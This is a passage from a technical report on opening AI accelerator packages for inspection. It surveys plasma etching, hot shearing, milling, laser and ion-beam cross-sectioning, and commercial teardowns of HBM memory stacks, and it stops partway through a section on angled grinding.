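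In an ultrasonic water bath, sound creates tiny bubbles whose collapse breaks up the crust within a few seconds. *Enabling True Root Cause Failure Analysis Using an Atmospheric Oxygen-Only Plasma* (Heusinger-Jonda, Tang and Beenakker, 2021) describes a commercial machine that automates the cycle. It etches the package, submerges it in deionized water and dries it, removing another layer each cycle until the die is bare. The machine comes from JIACO Instruments, a Dutch company that grew out of Tang's research.

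The ultrasonic wash also carries a small risk. Tang kept it to about 10 seconds because ultrasound can damage thin wires. A 2.5D accelerator has no such wires, but its very thin silicon loses support as the polymer is removed, so short baths still seem wise.

The number of cycles one package needs is hard to predict from another. Tang etched three molding compounds with the same mixture of oxygen and CF4, and under most settings one lost volume at about a fifth of the rate of the others. The size of the silica particles made no apparent difference, so Tang thought the type of epoxy was responsible. An inspector with several accelerators of the same model should practice on the least important one.

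Adding CF4 to the microwave plasma speeds up etching considerably, but it can damage the die's passivation near the end of the process. Once the top of the compound has become porous, fluorine can pass through it and etch the passivation while the die still looks covered. Tang found that at least 30 µm of compound had to remain to prevent this. On a bare die, 10 seconds of exposure stripped the passivation completely. The solution was to remove most of the compound with fluorine and finish with oxygen alone.

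*Fast Etching of Molding Compound by an Ar/O2/CF4 Plasma and Process Improvements*, a 2012 paper from Delft, reports that plasma removed 350 µm of compound in six minutes, at least ten times faster than conventional plasma etchers. Tang's thesis describes what appears to be the same procedure. Four minutes with CF4 removed about 300 µm, two minutes with oxygen alone removed the last 50 µm, and a 10-second bath removed the silica. More than 20 samples treated this way still worked normally.

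This method would probably be much slower on an accelerator. The samples were SOT23 packages about 3 mm long, so the jet could cover nearly the whole package at once. The GH100 package has more than 250 times the area of the jet. The samples also contained simple diodes under a fairly even layer of compound, which made it easy to decide when to turn off the fluorine. In a 2.5D package, the compound runs down between dies and over the edges of the interposer, and its depth varies.

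### Opening a molded 2.5D module

*Methods to Enable Fault Isolation on 2.5D Molded Interposer Packages* (Hunt, Bader and colleagues, 2021) describes a test at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries to find a broken connection in a module with a large test die and four smaller ones on a silicon interposer. The break was in a chain of wiring links around the interposer's perimeter. Molding compound covered the chain from above, and the substrate blocked access from below. The team estimated the break's position by measuring capacitance from each end of the chain, but they had to expose the wiring to find it exactly.

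They considered acid unsuitable because the compound extended to the edge of the interposer, which would have made it difficult to mask off an area, and because the acid might have attacked the substrate. They tried a conventional oxygen plasma, but it was far too slow. Adding CF4 and using an ultrasonic bath between etches allowed them to remove the compound in a few hours. But when the surface of the interposer began to appear, the fluorine attacked its passivation and damaged the chain they wanted to examine.

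Switching to pure oxygen near the end, as Tang had done, was not practical. The plasma was removing compound from the side of the interposer as well as the top, so some of the surface would have been bare before the switch.

The team then combined a laser with microwave plasma. The laser thinned the compound to 200 µm where they expected the break. A plasma of argon and oxygen, without CF4, removed the rest in 12 cycles of etching and washing, which took about 11 hours. This left the top of the interposer intact, including the passivation. The plasma also removed some of the solder mask, a protective polymer coating on the substrate, although the team had limited the affected area with masks and a suitable scanning path.

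The team then soldered wires to the balls under the package and put the whole module into a large electron microscope, where they traced the break to a single link. When they cut into that link with an ion beam, they found a manufacturing defect. The opening had therefore preserved the fault well enough for them to find and explain it, which is better evidence than the clean surface.

The plasma was slow, removing about 18 µm of compound per hour, compared with an average of 58 µm per minute at Delft. The comparison is rough because the areas were different and some of the 11 hours presumably went on washing and drying. Newer equipment may be faster. Kolasa (2025), in *Product News*, reports that JIACO has announced an upgrade that increases processing speed by up to 100 percent, which would at best cut 11 hours to five and a half.

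The 11 hours also covered only part of one module, along one edge. Clearing a whole accelerator this way could take days. An inspector who knows from the scan where to look can save most of that time by opening a small window, which also leaves the rest of the package available for a second examination.

### Underfill beneath the dies

In the test on Nvidia's P100 accelerator, Biswas and colleagues from the University of Florida and JIACO cleared the slot between the GPU and the memory but could not clear the space beneath the dies. Electron microscope images of the bottom of the slot showed distinct patterns on the interposer. The team thought some of the patterns might be connections, but would have had to remove more material to be sure.

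They report that the plasma did no damage, based on images that are reasonable evidence of the surfaces' condition but little evidence of whether the chip still worked. They list preparing a commercial package while keeping it electrically active as future research.

The microbumps are hard to reach because the gap under a die is very thin compared with the die's width. If the gap is 30 µm high and the die measures 25 by 19 mm, like the logic die in Samsung's test package, the middle of the die is 9.5 mm from the nearest edge, more than 300 times the height of the gap. Oxygen atoms would have to travel that far between the bumps within about 2 milliseconds. Underfill also contains filler, which the water would have to flush out through the same gap.

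Tang encountered a milder form of the problem in packages with two dense layers of wires. After nine three-minute cycles of oxygen plasma, some compound remained under the wires because they diverted the gas and the silica crust slowed the gas that got past them. Adding a little CF4 cleared the space in seven cycles but also etched parts of the die. The obstruction is much worse under an accelerator's dies, and the GlobalFoundries test suggests that fluorine would damage the interposer before it freed anything.

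The plasma can reach microbumps if the analyst first cuts the package open from the side. In *Benefits of using a CF4-Free Microwave Induced Plasma (MIP) Spot Etch Process*, Distelhurst, Bader and colleagues (2020) describe doing this with 2.5D modules at GlobalFoundries. They ground the module in cross-section and stopped just before the first row of microbumps. Oxygen plasma then removed the underfill from the cut face, which was more than 10 mm long, exposing the bumps so the team could examine the joints with electron and ion beams. Because the grinder never touched the bumps, any crack or void in them was more likely to be original. The method gives a good view of how the manufacturer made the joints, but the grinding destroys part of the module.

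*Advanced Package Sample Preparation Leveraging Precision CNC-based Milling and Selective Microwave Induced Plasma Etching* (Sanchez, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers at Nvidia opened packages from below with a computer-controlled mill and oxygen plasma. A slide presentation from JIACO, *Microwave Induced Plasma (MIP) for sample preparation in semiconductor failure analysis* (Tibben, 2025), summarizes the results. In one case, the engineers milled up through the substrate to the joints under the interposer. In another, they exposed the microbumps between the interposer and the GPU die. Both times, the plasma removed the underfill only in a small area.

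This is probably the most relevant demonstration for an inspector, since it involved a silicon interposer, a GPU and the company that designs the accelerators. Approaching from below also leaves the tops of the dies untouched. But Tibben's slides omit the etching times and the number of failed attempts. The engineers also had to remove part of the interposer to reach the microbumps, so an inspector should choose a spot where the interposer's wiring doesn't matter.

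In both methods, the plasma works because cutting gives it a short path to the underfill. Neither method removes all the underfill from beneath a large die, and an inspector would have to remove it all to lift the die off with its microbumps intact.

### Is any opening "artifact-free"?

In failure analysis, an artifact is a feature created during preparation that someone might mistake for part of the original. Heusinger-Jonda and colleagues call microwave plasma artifact-free. In an article on the industry site 3D InCites, Heusinger-Jonda goes further, writing that the process guarantees that preparation introduces no artifacts in 2.5D packages. EAG, a commercial laboratory, makes the narrower claim that the plasma does not damage bonding wires or aluminum contact pads.

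Some of this evidence comes from people who sell the equipment. Heusinger-Jonda joined JIACO as a sales engineer, and Tang is its president and cofounder, according to their biographies. Tang also coauthored the P100 test, the 2020 underfill study and the Nvidia paper. Another coauthor of the Nvidia paper works for Allied High Tech, an equipment maker. *Enhanced sample preparation of advanced semiconductor device package with microwave induced plasma* (Tan, 2025), a Nanyang Technological University thesis with ties to AMD, also reports exposing defects without damage. But Tang and a JIACO colleague coauthored a related paper with Tan.

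The 2021 GlobalFoundries test is the most independent evidence because all four authors worked for the chipmaker, although one of them, Bader, had written the underfill study with JIACO the year before. Still, GlobalFoundries and Nvidia use these methods to find faults in their own chips, and they would have little reason to keep using a tool that destroyed those faults.

Good evidence shows that an oxygen plasma without CF4 spares silicon, passivation and most metal, but "artifact-free" is too strong. The plasma stripped solder mask from the GlobalFoundries module, and Tang found that it can oxidize copper if exposure is too long or too hot. The evidence that chips still work afterward comes mainly from devices much simpler than accelerators, such as Tang's diodes and a memory card that kept its data. *Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing* (2026)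 also describes as damage-free a newer version of the process that adds CF4 to etch bulk silicon, but that version needs separate testing on accelerators.

Unlike most failure analysts, an inspector may need the polymer as evidence. The material between memory dies, for example, can be a clue to who stacked them. The plasma burns the polymer and the bath washes away the filler, so before starting, the inspector should cut out small pieces of the molding compound and, if possible, the underfill, and store them separately.

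The GlobalFoundries, P100 and Nvidia tests all used silicon interposers, where oxygen plasma stops by itself. It would not stop at the polymer wiring layers of the CoWoS-L interposers in new packages such as AMD's MI455X. Heusinger-Jonda's article lists polyimide, a common insulator in such layers, among the materials that the plasma removes. The inspector would have to judge the depth from the scan and stop the plasma in time, or leave some compound in place to protect the interposer.

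## Demonstrations of separating logic dies from the interposer

Removing the lid and the upper molding compound exposes the backs of the dies. The wiring and most of the markings face the interposer. To reach them, the inspector has to take a die off the interposer, destroy one of the two, or cut through both.

### Why melting the solder is not enough

Melting the solder does not free a die, because the cured underfill still holds it. Ayotte, Richard and Sullivan (2016) explain in their GlobalFoundries patent, *Induction heating for underfill removal and chip rework*, that underfill keeps the solder joints from shearing when the chip and the substrate expand by different amounts. Underfill that does this well will also resist a technician's attempt to slide the chip off.

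The patent's solution is an underfill that softens again when heated. It contains magnetic particles, typically 1 to 10 µm across, and a varying magnetic field heats the particles, which heat the polymer around them. An operator can then suck or blow the soft polymer out of the gap. Alternatively, the operator can melt the solder as well and turn the assembly upside down with a weight attached to the chip, so that the chip drops off. This method only helps an inspector if the manufacturer used such an underfill, and the patent is not evidence that any manufacturer has.

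*Un-fill electronics packaging material* (Soh, 2024), a student project at Nanyang Technological University, tested ways to remove ordinary underfill between components and circuit boards. A rework station, which melts the solder and lifts the component, worked only where the underfill had bonded weakly. Hot air worked when Soh also applied a shearing force. An infrared heater warmed the whole board and displaced several components at once.

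That last result suggests a problem for accelerators too. The microbumps above the interposer and the C4 bumps below it both contain solder, probably with similar melting points, so heating the whole package would soften both sets of joints together, and the inspector couldn't use heat alone to choose which set opens.

### Pushing the die off

*Hot Shear Apparatus and Method for Removing a Semiconductor Chip* (Gospe and Chiu, 2000), an Intel patent, describes a machine for shearing an underfilled chip off its substrate. A steel fixture encloses the package, and a metal plate rests against one edge of the chip. The fixture heats to 177 °C and stays there for 20 minutes. The plate then pushes the chip sideways at 5 cm per minute with a force of about 450 newtons, roughly the weight of a 45 kg object.

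At that temperature the epoxy has softened but the substrate has not begun to decompose. The main improvement was keeping the temperature steady, since technicians had previously heated packages in an oven and sheared them outside it, where they cooled unpredictably. The fixture is not hot enough to melt common lead-free solder, so in a modern package the plate would have to break solid joints unless the operator raised the temperature.

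Shearing could in principle preserve both the logic die and the interposer, destroying only the joints between them. But the patent deals with a single chip on an organic substrate, and an accelerator would be much harder to take apart this way. The required force grows with the bonded area, so at the same stress, Samsung's 25 by 19 mm logic die would need almost five times as much force as a chip 10 mm square. Samsung's die also sat only 60 µm from its neighbors, so it would hit a memory stack almost immediately if pushed toward one. The inspector would have to push in a direction with no neighbor or remove the neighbor first.

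The interposer has to withstand the same force, and it may be only about 100 µm thick. It rests on a second layer of underfill, which has also softened. The interposer might crack or slide off the substrate with the die still attached. Even if the die comes off, the breaking joints could tear metal from its surface. An inspector should try this on a spare package first.

Chemicals can replace some of the force used to separate a chip from its substrate. Shih and Duh removed the heat sink and the ceramic substrate from their flip chips, separated the solder bumps and then cleaned the remaining solder off the chip. They used different temperatures for leaded, high-lead and lead-free solder. The process damaged the substrate but left the chip surfaces good enough for failure analysis, and even for the normal resoldering procedure.

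On an intact 2.5D module, a liquid would struggle as much as plasma to get under a large die, and the outer microbumps, which acid corrodes, would be exposed to it the longest. Chemicals are therefore more useful after the inspector has removed the silicon on one side of the joint.

### Removing the interposer from below

To reach the logic die's wiring, an inspector can turn the package over and remove everything beneath the die. Testing laboratories already extract simpler chips in a similar way. EAG's *Package to Die* describes polishing a flip-chip package until the connections are gone, then cleaning the circuitry with a brief chemical etch. The etch is safe if the passivation covers the chip's outermost wiring. If that wiring lies on top of the passivation, chemicals can damage it, so EAG recommends working from the back of the silicon and along the sides of the die instead.

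On an accelerator, the inspector would first attach the tops of the dies to a rigid support, then mill away the solder balls, most of the substrate and the C4 bumps. The inspector would then thin the interposer more slowly because the microbumps are just beyond it.

Removing the interposer exposes the underfill. If the gap is 30 µm high, oxygen plasma has to etch only 30 µm upward, instead of 9.5 mm sideways to reach the middle of the die. The inspector can then clear the underfill, remove the solder and see the front of the die, with its pads and thick outer wiring. Sanchez and colleagues opened only a small area from this side, and exposing a whole die would require the same precision over a much larger area.

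The dies in a package share one interposer, so cutting it away from below to expose the logic dies also exposes the undersides of the memory stacks. The cut destroys the substrate, the interposer and eventually the microbumps, and it may not reach every logic die. In AMD's MI300A, for example, the input/output dies would still hide the compute dies.

The thin silicon needs new support as the polymer and interposer are removed. In a 2021 discussion reported by Electronic Device Failure Analysis, Jim Colvin of FA Instruments recommended supporting thinned samples with a low-stress molding compound, blank silicon or additional underfill. Colvin also warned that packages absorb moisture, which strains them from inside. Removing part of the package changes the balance of forces and can cause layers to separate.

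### Thinning the die from above

The opposite approach is to remove the logic die and keep the interposer. The inspector grinds away most of the roughly 0.7 mm of plain silicon on the back of the die, then switches to a gentler method near the circuitry.

Failure analysts have their own reasons to separate logic dies from the interposer. Chuan Zhang of Nvidia wrote in Electronic Device Failure Analysis that newer optical and electron-beam tools require ever thinner silicon, or none at all. Zhang added that complex packages make it hard to prepare one die without damaging the other components.

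Tibben shows a microwave plasma removing the bulk silicon from a small area until the circuitry is visible from behind. In *Microwave Induced Plasma Etching for Selective Organic and Silicon Deprocessing*, Intel and JIACO's silicon-etching process preserved copper pads and silicon dioxide, the glassy insulator in chips. It may not preserve the transistors, which are partly silicon. An inspector who wants to measure the transistors should stop while a thin layer still covers them, then finish that area more carefully.

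An inspector working from the back of the die reaches the transistors first, then the finest wiring, then the thicker layers. This order helps the inspector identify the manufacturing process, because the smallest features are still intact when they are reached. Markings in the outer metal come last, after the inspector has removed nearly the whole die. The surface may be uneven by then, so the inspector should photograph every layer.

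With the die gone, oxygen plasma can reach the underfill from directly above and remove it, exposing the top of the interposer and any microbumps still attached. The silicon etch uses CF4, which damaged the interposer in the GlobalFoundries test, so the inspector should confine the etch to the back of the die and leave molding compound over the rest of the interposer until the etch is finished.

### Choosing what to keep

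While the logic die and interposer are both in place, the underfill between them can be attacked only at its edges. Destroying either piece exposes the whole joint, so keeping one usually means destroying the other.

| Route | Logic die | Interposer | What becomes visible first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and shear | May survive, with broken joints | May survive, but could crack | The facing surfaces of both |
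| Milling from below | Survives | Destroyed | The die's pads and outer wiring |
| Thinning from above | Destroyed layer by layer | Survives | The die's transistors |
| Cross-section | Lost only near the cut | Lost only near the cut | The edges of all the layers |

With two packages of the same model, an inspector can open one from below to examine the die's markings and outer wiring, and the other from above to examine the transistors and the interposer. The inspector should first scan both packages to check that they contain the same arrangement of dies and bumps.

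Matching scans do not prove that the packages have the same history, because the manufacturer may have made the logic dies in different months or bought the memory from different suppliers. An inspector can reasonably apply findings about the design from one package to the other, and findings about the process too if a small cross-section of each die shows matching transistors. Serial numbers and lot codes belong to only one package, so a second sample will not help establish whether the manufacturer declared a particular die. For that, the inspector has to choose the route that preserves the die's identifier.

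An inspector with only one package will usually learn more about origin from the logic die than from the interposer, so milling from below seems the better default. The inspector can still delayer the freed die later to examine its transistors. This default doesn't apply when the interposer's maker is in dispute.

### Milling a warped package

Both milling routes depend on stopping at the same layer across the whole package, which is difficult because large packages bend. According to *Floorplet* (2023), a paper on arranging chiplets, how much they bend depends partly on the molding compound's thickness and type and on how much of the package the chiplets cover.

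A simple example shows why a small bend matters. Suppose a mill approaches the microbumps from below, and the area of interest is a circle 50 mm across that bows by 60 µm. The rim is closer to the cutter than the center, so a flat cut goes deeper into the layers at the rim. The extra depth at a distance r from the center is roughly

h = 60 µm × (r / R)²

where R is the radius of the circle, 25 mm. Assume that the microbump layer is 30 µm thick, that the die's wiring adds another 15 µm, and that the dies cover the whole circle. The operator stops when the cutter has just removed the last of the interposer at the center.

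The depth and the enclosed area both grow with the square of the distance from the center, so equal steps in depth cover equal shares of the area. The cut exposes microbumps over the inner half of the circle and die wiring over the next quarter. By then it has destroyed the wiring and transistors in the outer quarter. Stopping 30 µm earlier would save all the wiring but leave the inner half covered by the interposer.

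Engineers at Nvidia presented a way around this in October 2026. *Adaptive Milling Guided by a 3D Digital Twin for Large-Area Deprocessing* (2026), by Renliang Yuan and colleagues, describes a mill that cuts to different depths in different places. A three-dimensional computer model of the package determines how much to remove at each point. During milling, a camera repeatedly photographs the surface from above, and the system uses the images to identify the exposed layer at each point and update the model. For the much thinner layers inside a die, the team used an ion beam instead and varied its dose from place to place.

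The team exposed the C4 bumps uniformly over about 2,500 mm². This is close to the 2,700 mm² limit for a CoWoS-S interposer, so the method works at the scale of a real accelerator.

A brochure from EAG (2025) already offered computer-controlled milling that follows the contour of a warped sample. Nvidia added continuous checking. A photograph shows which layer the cutter has reached, whereas a shape measured at the start can become wrong as milling releases stress and the package bends differently.

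C4 bumps are a fairly easy target, however. They were about 67 µm tall in Samsung's package, so even a flat cut could stay within them if the package bowed by no more than 60 µm. The microbump layer in the example is less than half as thick. A cut from below that stops at the C4 bumps also leaves the whole interposer between the cut and the die. Yuan and colleagues tested the ion-beam version on an uneven region of a die, which suggests that the approach can work at finer scales, but exposing every microbump under a large GPU would be much harder.

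### Cutting a cross-section instead

An inspector who doesn't need to see the whole surface of the die can cut through the package instead of separating the die from the interposer. The cut shows the die, microbumps and interposer from the side, still joined. The inspector can then measure each layer and joint, and examine the transistors along the cut with an electron microscope. This may be enough to identify the manufacturing process, but it is unlikely to reveal a serial number.

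The traditional method is to saw out a piece, set it in epoxy and polish it down to the target. ZEISS puts the accuracy of this method at about 15 µm, more than half the width of a 25 µm microbump, and says a good section through one row of C4 bumps can take more than two days. Rodgers (2022) notes that mechanical polishing and broad ion beams cover large areas well but give limited control over where they stop. A focused ion beam is far more precise but extremely slow.

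ZEISS sells an instrument that combines an ion beam with a femtosecond laser, whose pulses are so short that they remove material with very little heating. In a 2020 article, ZEISS listed the time needed to remove half a cubic millimeter of silicon as four minutes with this laser, two days with a xenon plasma ion beam and fifteen days with a gallium ion beam.

Those times do not match the removal rates in the same article. They fit a cube 0.5 mm on each side, which has a volume of 0.125 mm³ rather than 0.5 mm³. The last two columns below give the times, calculated from ZEISS's rates, to remove 0.5 mm³ and to remove all the silicon in a 25 by 19 by 0.7 mm die.

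| Tool | Silicon removed per second | Published time | Half a cubic millimeter | Whole die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femtosecond laser | 540,000 µm³ | 4 minutes | 15 minutes | 7 days |
| Xenon plasma ion beam | 670 µm³ | 2 days | 9 days | 16 years |
| Gallium ion beam | 100 µm³ | 15 days | 58 days | 105 years |

The error applies equally to all three tools, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. The laser is about 800 times faster than the plasma beam and 5,400 times faster than the gallium beam. 3D-Micromac, which also sells laser systems, reports a job that took 23 minutes by laser and would have taken up to six months with a gallium beam. Both companies benefit if lasers look faster, but the gap is so large that the laser would still be far ahead even if they had exaggerated substantially. The last column also shows why analysts thin a whole die with a grinder or a mill and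 save ion beams for small areas.

ZEISS demonstrated the combination of laser and gallium beam on a 3D test package with microbumps under a die 725 µm thick, about the same depth of silicon as in an accelerator. An X-ray scan had found a 5 µm void in one bump. The laser dug an opening of 0.9 by 0.9 by 1.0 mm and smoothed its wall in 29 minutes. The gallium beam then took 22 minutes to polish a strip 110 µm wide until it reached the void. The cut took 51 minutes in total, excluding the X-ray scan.

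The laser damages a thin layer beside the cut, which ZEISS says is less than 1 µm deep under good conditions. Mohammadi Anaei, May and colleagues report a depth of less than about 150 nm in *Correlative Laser–FIB/SEM Workflows for Metrology, Inspection, and Characterization of Advanced Microelectronics Packaging*. Several of them work for Tescan, which makes the laser tool they used. Like ZEISS, they use the ion beam only for the final polish. An inspector can measure a microbump on a surface with 150 nm of damage, but that much damage would obscure the features of a modern transistor, so identifying the process still requires the ion beam.

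A laser cut of this size affects less than a thousandth of the area of a large package, so it is a sensible step before either milling route. The inspector can cut a corner of the logic die, measure the thickness of every layer and use the measurements to plan the rest of the work.

### Stress and laser damage in large packages

Vendors tend to publish their successes, so discussions among equipment users give a better idea of what goes wrong. *ISTFA 2025 Sample Prep User Group* (Electronic Device Failure Analysis, 2026) summarizes a session with more than 80 attendees at the 2025 symposium.

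Susan Li of the chip designer Marvell Technology described the difficulty of preparing large 2.5D and 3D packages. Polishing introduces mechanical stress, which analysts then have to relieve, and it makes faults harder to locate. One suggestion from the session was to deliberately create small delaminations so that the area of interest could relax. This might save the die's wiring, but an inspector could later mistake the cracks for original damage. Anyone who uses the technique on evidence should record where and when they did it.

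Stress also matters when an analyst removes only one die. ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025) lists a paper by Chris Richardson and Skylar Fox on how the main die relaxes when the chiplets around it are mechanically removed. An inspector who removes a memory stack to make room for shearing, or desolders it for reuse, should therefore measure the remaining dies again before cutting further.

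The panel at the 2025 session also called laser delayering inconsistent and potentially damaging. At the 2022 symposium, Wentao Qin of ON Semi had shown examples of lasers opening windows in the back of flip chips without cracking or chipping them, according to Electronic Device Failure Analysis. These reports are compatible because a damaged layer 1 µm deep does no harm in the hundreds of micrometers of plain silicon at the back of a die, but could extend through several layers of fine wiring during delayering.

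Attendees in 2022 worried that silica particles in the molding compound can act as lenses and focus the laser onto the die while some compound still covers it. This is another reason to finish with plasma. Electronic Device Failure Analysis reports that at the 2024 symposium, Chandu Tanukonda of Intel called microwave plasma promising for these packages but acknowledged its long processing times.

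For delayering, the 2025 panel preferred a combination of dry etching and mechanical polishing, with repeated inspection and sacrificial material to protect thin layers. Attendees thought AI was most practical for sample preparation in high-volume manufacturing, mainly for recognizing layers in images, and less practical for unique samples. Less than a year later, Nvidia's adaptive mill identified layers from images, but Nvidia can practice on many copies of its own packages, while an inspector may have only one or two.

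### Packages with silicon bridges

A CoWoS-L interposer is harder to remove evenly than a single piece of silicon. A mill cutting from below reaches silicon bridges, molding compound and copper posts side by side. These materials wear at different rates, so polishing will probably leave an uneven surface even if the package is flat.

Cross-section photographs of Apple's M1 Ultra processor, published by IEEE (2023), show a die and a bridge with their circuits facing each other across a layer of microbumps. One underfill surrounds these joints, and another is used elsewhere. An inspector who grinds up from below reaches the back of the bridge first and destroys its wiring just before reaching the die. As with an interposer, the inspector therefore has to choose whether to preserve the bridge or the die.

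Bridges also make shearing less promising. Each bridge sits under the edges of two dies, so pushing one die pulls on the bridge and, through it, the other die.

These connections are hard even to test without opening the package. In *EOTPR Fine Pitch Probing for Die-to-Die Interconnect Failure Analysis*, Zee, Qiu and colleagues (2025) explain that the substrate gives no direct access to the connections between dies. They exposed the bumps of a package that contained a silicon bridge and sent very short electrical pulses along a faulty connection. A pulse reflects from a break, and the delay of the reflection shows how far away the break is. The method located the defect with reasonable accuracy and needed little preparation, which reduced the risk of destroying the defect before anyone had seen it.

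Plasma may work better on bridges than on a continuous interposer. Oxygen plasma applied from below could strip the compound from around the bridges and leave them hanging from the dies. Bridges are also narrower than a GPU die. Under a bridge 4 mm wide, the plasma has to travel only 2 mm to reach the middle of the underfill, compared with 9.5 mm under the GPU die. That is still more than 60 times the height of a 30 µm gap, so the inspector might still have to grind the bridge away.

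The test interposer described by Hu and colleagues contained more than ten bridges, so an inspector could grind through some of them to reach the dies and preserve others for examination. The preserved bridges partly substitute for a second sample, although bridges in the same package can come from different wafers.

Other packages have no interposer. Intel's EMIB places the bridges inside the package substrate, as Biswas and colleagues describe. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that a newer version called EMIB-T is expected in Google's TPU v9 accelerator and considers it the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages. To reach the logic die from below, an inspector would have to remove the substrate and the bridges together, so they would first need to cut out any bridge worth keeping.

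## Commercial teardowns and laboratory studies of HBM stacks

Most of the dies in a large AI accelerator are in its memory. The eight memory stacks in AMD's MI300X contain 104 dies, since each stack has 12 memory dies on a base die. The stacks usually come from a different company than the logic dies, so an inspector has to examine them separately.

An intact stack is fairly sturdy, because it is a solid block about as thick as an unstacked logic die. The dies inside it are typically only 30 to 50 µm thick, and solder and polymer hold them flat. An inspector can remove the block whole, but is unlikely to separate it into 13 undamaged dies.

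### Getting the stack off the accelerator

The simplest method is probably to saw around the stack, through the interposer and substrate. The stack comes away with a piece of interposer still attached, which preserves the lowest joints. But the gap between dies in Samsung's test package was only 60 µm, so a cut between the stack and the logic die could easily damage either one.

Hot shearing, the method in Intel's patent, suits a memory stack better than a large logic die. The base die of SK hynix's HBM3 covers about 106 mm², less than a quarter of the area of Samsung's logic die, so shearing it off at the same stress takes less than a quarter of the force. The plate should push against the base die at the bottom of the stack, because pushing higher up may first open one of the gaps inside the stack.

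Heat can also open those gaps, especially if the stack has absorbed moisture. *Predicting reliability behavior in HBM packages through numerical simulation*, by O, Hong and colleagues, describes tests at Samsung on stacks with film between the dies. The team kept groups of stacks at 85 °C and 85 percent relative humidity, then heated them to temperatures based on those used in soldering but deliberately higher. The longer the stacks had soaked, the more often the film separated from the dies. In stacks the team had baked dry, the film separated only at the highest temperature.

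The separation occurred mainly at the edges where two stacks stood side by side. A simulation suggested that moisture reaches these edges through the underfill between components. Inspectors rarely know how damp an old accelerator is, so they should bake it dry before shearing. The paper gives its peak temperatures and soaking times only as symbols, so it doesn't provide a safe limit.

Milling from below frees the stack without pushing it sideways, but destroys the interposer. Any removal method breaks the stack's connection to the rest of the package. The inspector should photograph and number each stack before removal, because a package with eight stacks could contain memory from more than one batch or supplier.

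### Counting and measuring the dies

A vertical cross-section shows every die in the stack at once. After the analyst grinds and polishes the stack to the chosen plane, electron microscope images show the number of dies, the thickness of each, the height of the gaps and how the manufacturer made the joints.

Grinding destroys everything on one side of the plane. If the plane is 1 mm from the edge of a die 10.5 mm wide, each die loses about a tenth of its area. A cut that close to the edge may miss the TSVs, so the inspector should use the earlier X-ray scan to choose the position.

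The dies in tall stacks are very thin. Samsung's HBM3E has 13 dies, and if the stack is 720 µm tall with 7 µm gaps between dies, they average about 49 µm. Most must be thinner than the average, because manufacturers make the top memory die thicker to absorb height variations and provide a flat surface, as TechInsights' *Towering Memory* explains. In a 16-layer HBM4 stack 775 µm tall with the same gaps, the average would be about 39 µm.

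An ion beam can make a cleaner section over a smaller area. *2D and 3D Metrology and Failure Analysis for High Bandwidth Memory Package* (2023) describes using xenon and argon plasma beams on an HBM package. ASM International's *49th International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2023) lists Mark McClendon of Thermo Fisher as an author of that paper and of another on reconstructing an HBM package in three dimensions. For the reconstruction, the instrument repeatedly cuts a thin slice and photographs the new surface. This produces a detailed digital model but destroys the material, so nobody can examine it later with another method.

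*Enhancing Cross-Sectional Milling Performance in Plasma Focused Ion Beam Using Shadow Masking* (2026) notes that plasma ion beams can produce curtaining, or streaks on the cut face, and that the weak outer part of the beam damages the surrounding area. The paper proposes a mask to reduce this damage. Without one, an analyst could mistake a streak for a defect in a joint.

### What teardown firms disclose

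Teardown firms have opened HBM stacks from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three main manufacturers. The teardowns show that analysts can remove memory from current accelerators and identify it, but the firms' public summaries contain few details.

TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* covers the first Micron HBM the firm analyzed. TechInsights took the stack from a Blackwell Ultra accelerator in an ASRock server and examined it with X-rays, cross-sections, electron microscopy and delayering. It found 12 memory dies of 24 gigabits each on a base die, and identified the memory process as Micron's D1β. The analysis extends down to the joint with the CoWoS-L interposer, which suggests at least one sample kept its lowest bumps.

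The full analysis also covers TSV density, bonding materials, underfill chemistry and the method Micron used to cut the dies from the wafer, but the public summary gives no results for these. An inspector can still use the list as a guide to what to preserve. For example, the cutting method leaves traces on the edges of the dies, so at least one side of the stack should stay clear of the saw and grinder.

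TechInsights has published two summaries on the Samsung memory in AMD's MI300X. *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X HBM Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* describes 12 memory dies with TSVs and solder microbumps, and explains that thinner dies allowed a taller stack than in Samsung's HBM2E. *Samsung HBM3 from AMD Instinct MI300X Memory Floorplan Analysis* gives each die's capacity as 16 Gb.

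The summary for Samsung's newer HBM3E, from the MI350X, doesn't quite fit with these. TechInsights reports that dies thinner than those in HBM3 allowed Samsung to increase the stack to 12 memory dies and a base die. But the HBM3 in the MI300X already had 12 memory dies. TechInsights may be comparing the HBM3E with Samsung's shorter HBM3 stacks, or the wording may be careless. Either way, an inspector shouldn't treat a sentence in a product summary as a measurement.

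Two firms have examined SK hynix's HBM3 from Nvidia's GH200. TechInsights extracted a memory die to study its layout. *SK Hynix HBM3*, by the market research firm Yole Group, is a full teardown with cross-sections in several places and separate analyses of the memory and base dies. It also reconstructs the manufacturing process and estimates its cost, but those parts rest partly on assumptions about yield, so they are weaker evidence than the photographs.

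TechInsights (2025) identified SK hynix as the supplier of the HBM3E in Nvidia's later B200 and counted eight memory dies above a controller die in each stack.

| Accelerator | Memory | Memory dies per stack | Capacity per die | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GH200 | SK hynix HBM3 | 8 | 16 Gb | 16 GB |
| Nvidia B200 | SK hynix HBM3E | 8 | Not given | Not given |
| AMD MI300X | Samsung HBM3 | 12 | 16 Gb | 24 GB |
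| AMD MI350X | Samsung HBM3E | 12 | Not given | Not given |
| Nvidia B300 | Micron HBM3E | 12 | 24 Gb | 36 GB |

Where the summaries give the number of dies, the capacity of each die and the capacity of the stack, the figures agree. Twelve 24 Gb dies hold 288 Gb, or 36 gigabytes (GB). Anyone who knows the two capacities can therefore calculate the number of memory dies without opening anything. The count is a useful check for substituted memory, but it is weak evidence of who made the stack.

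The summaries omit how the analysts removed the stacks, how many they opened and how many they broke. The public record therefore shows that extraction is possible, but not how likely it is to work on the first attempt. That likelihood matters more to an inspector, who may have only one accelerator with a particular serial number, than to a teardown firm, which can often buy another sample.

### Grinding at a shallow angle

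A vertical section shows each layer only edge-on. If the analyst grinds the stack at a shallow angle instead, the surface becomes a ramp on which each layer appears as a much wider strip. A layer of thickness t appears with a width of

w = t / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the ramp and the layers. The ramp descends by

d = L tan θ

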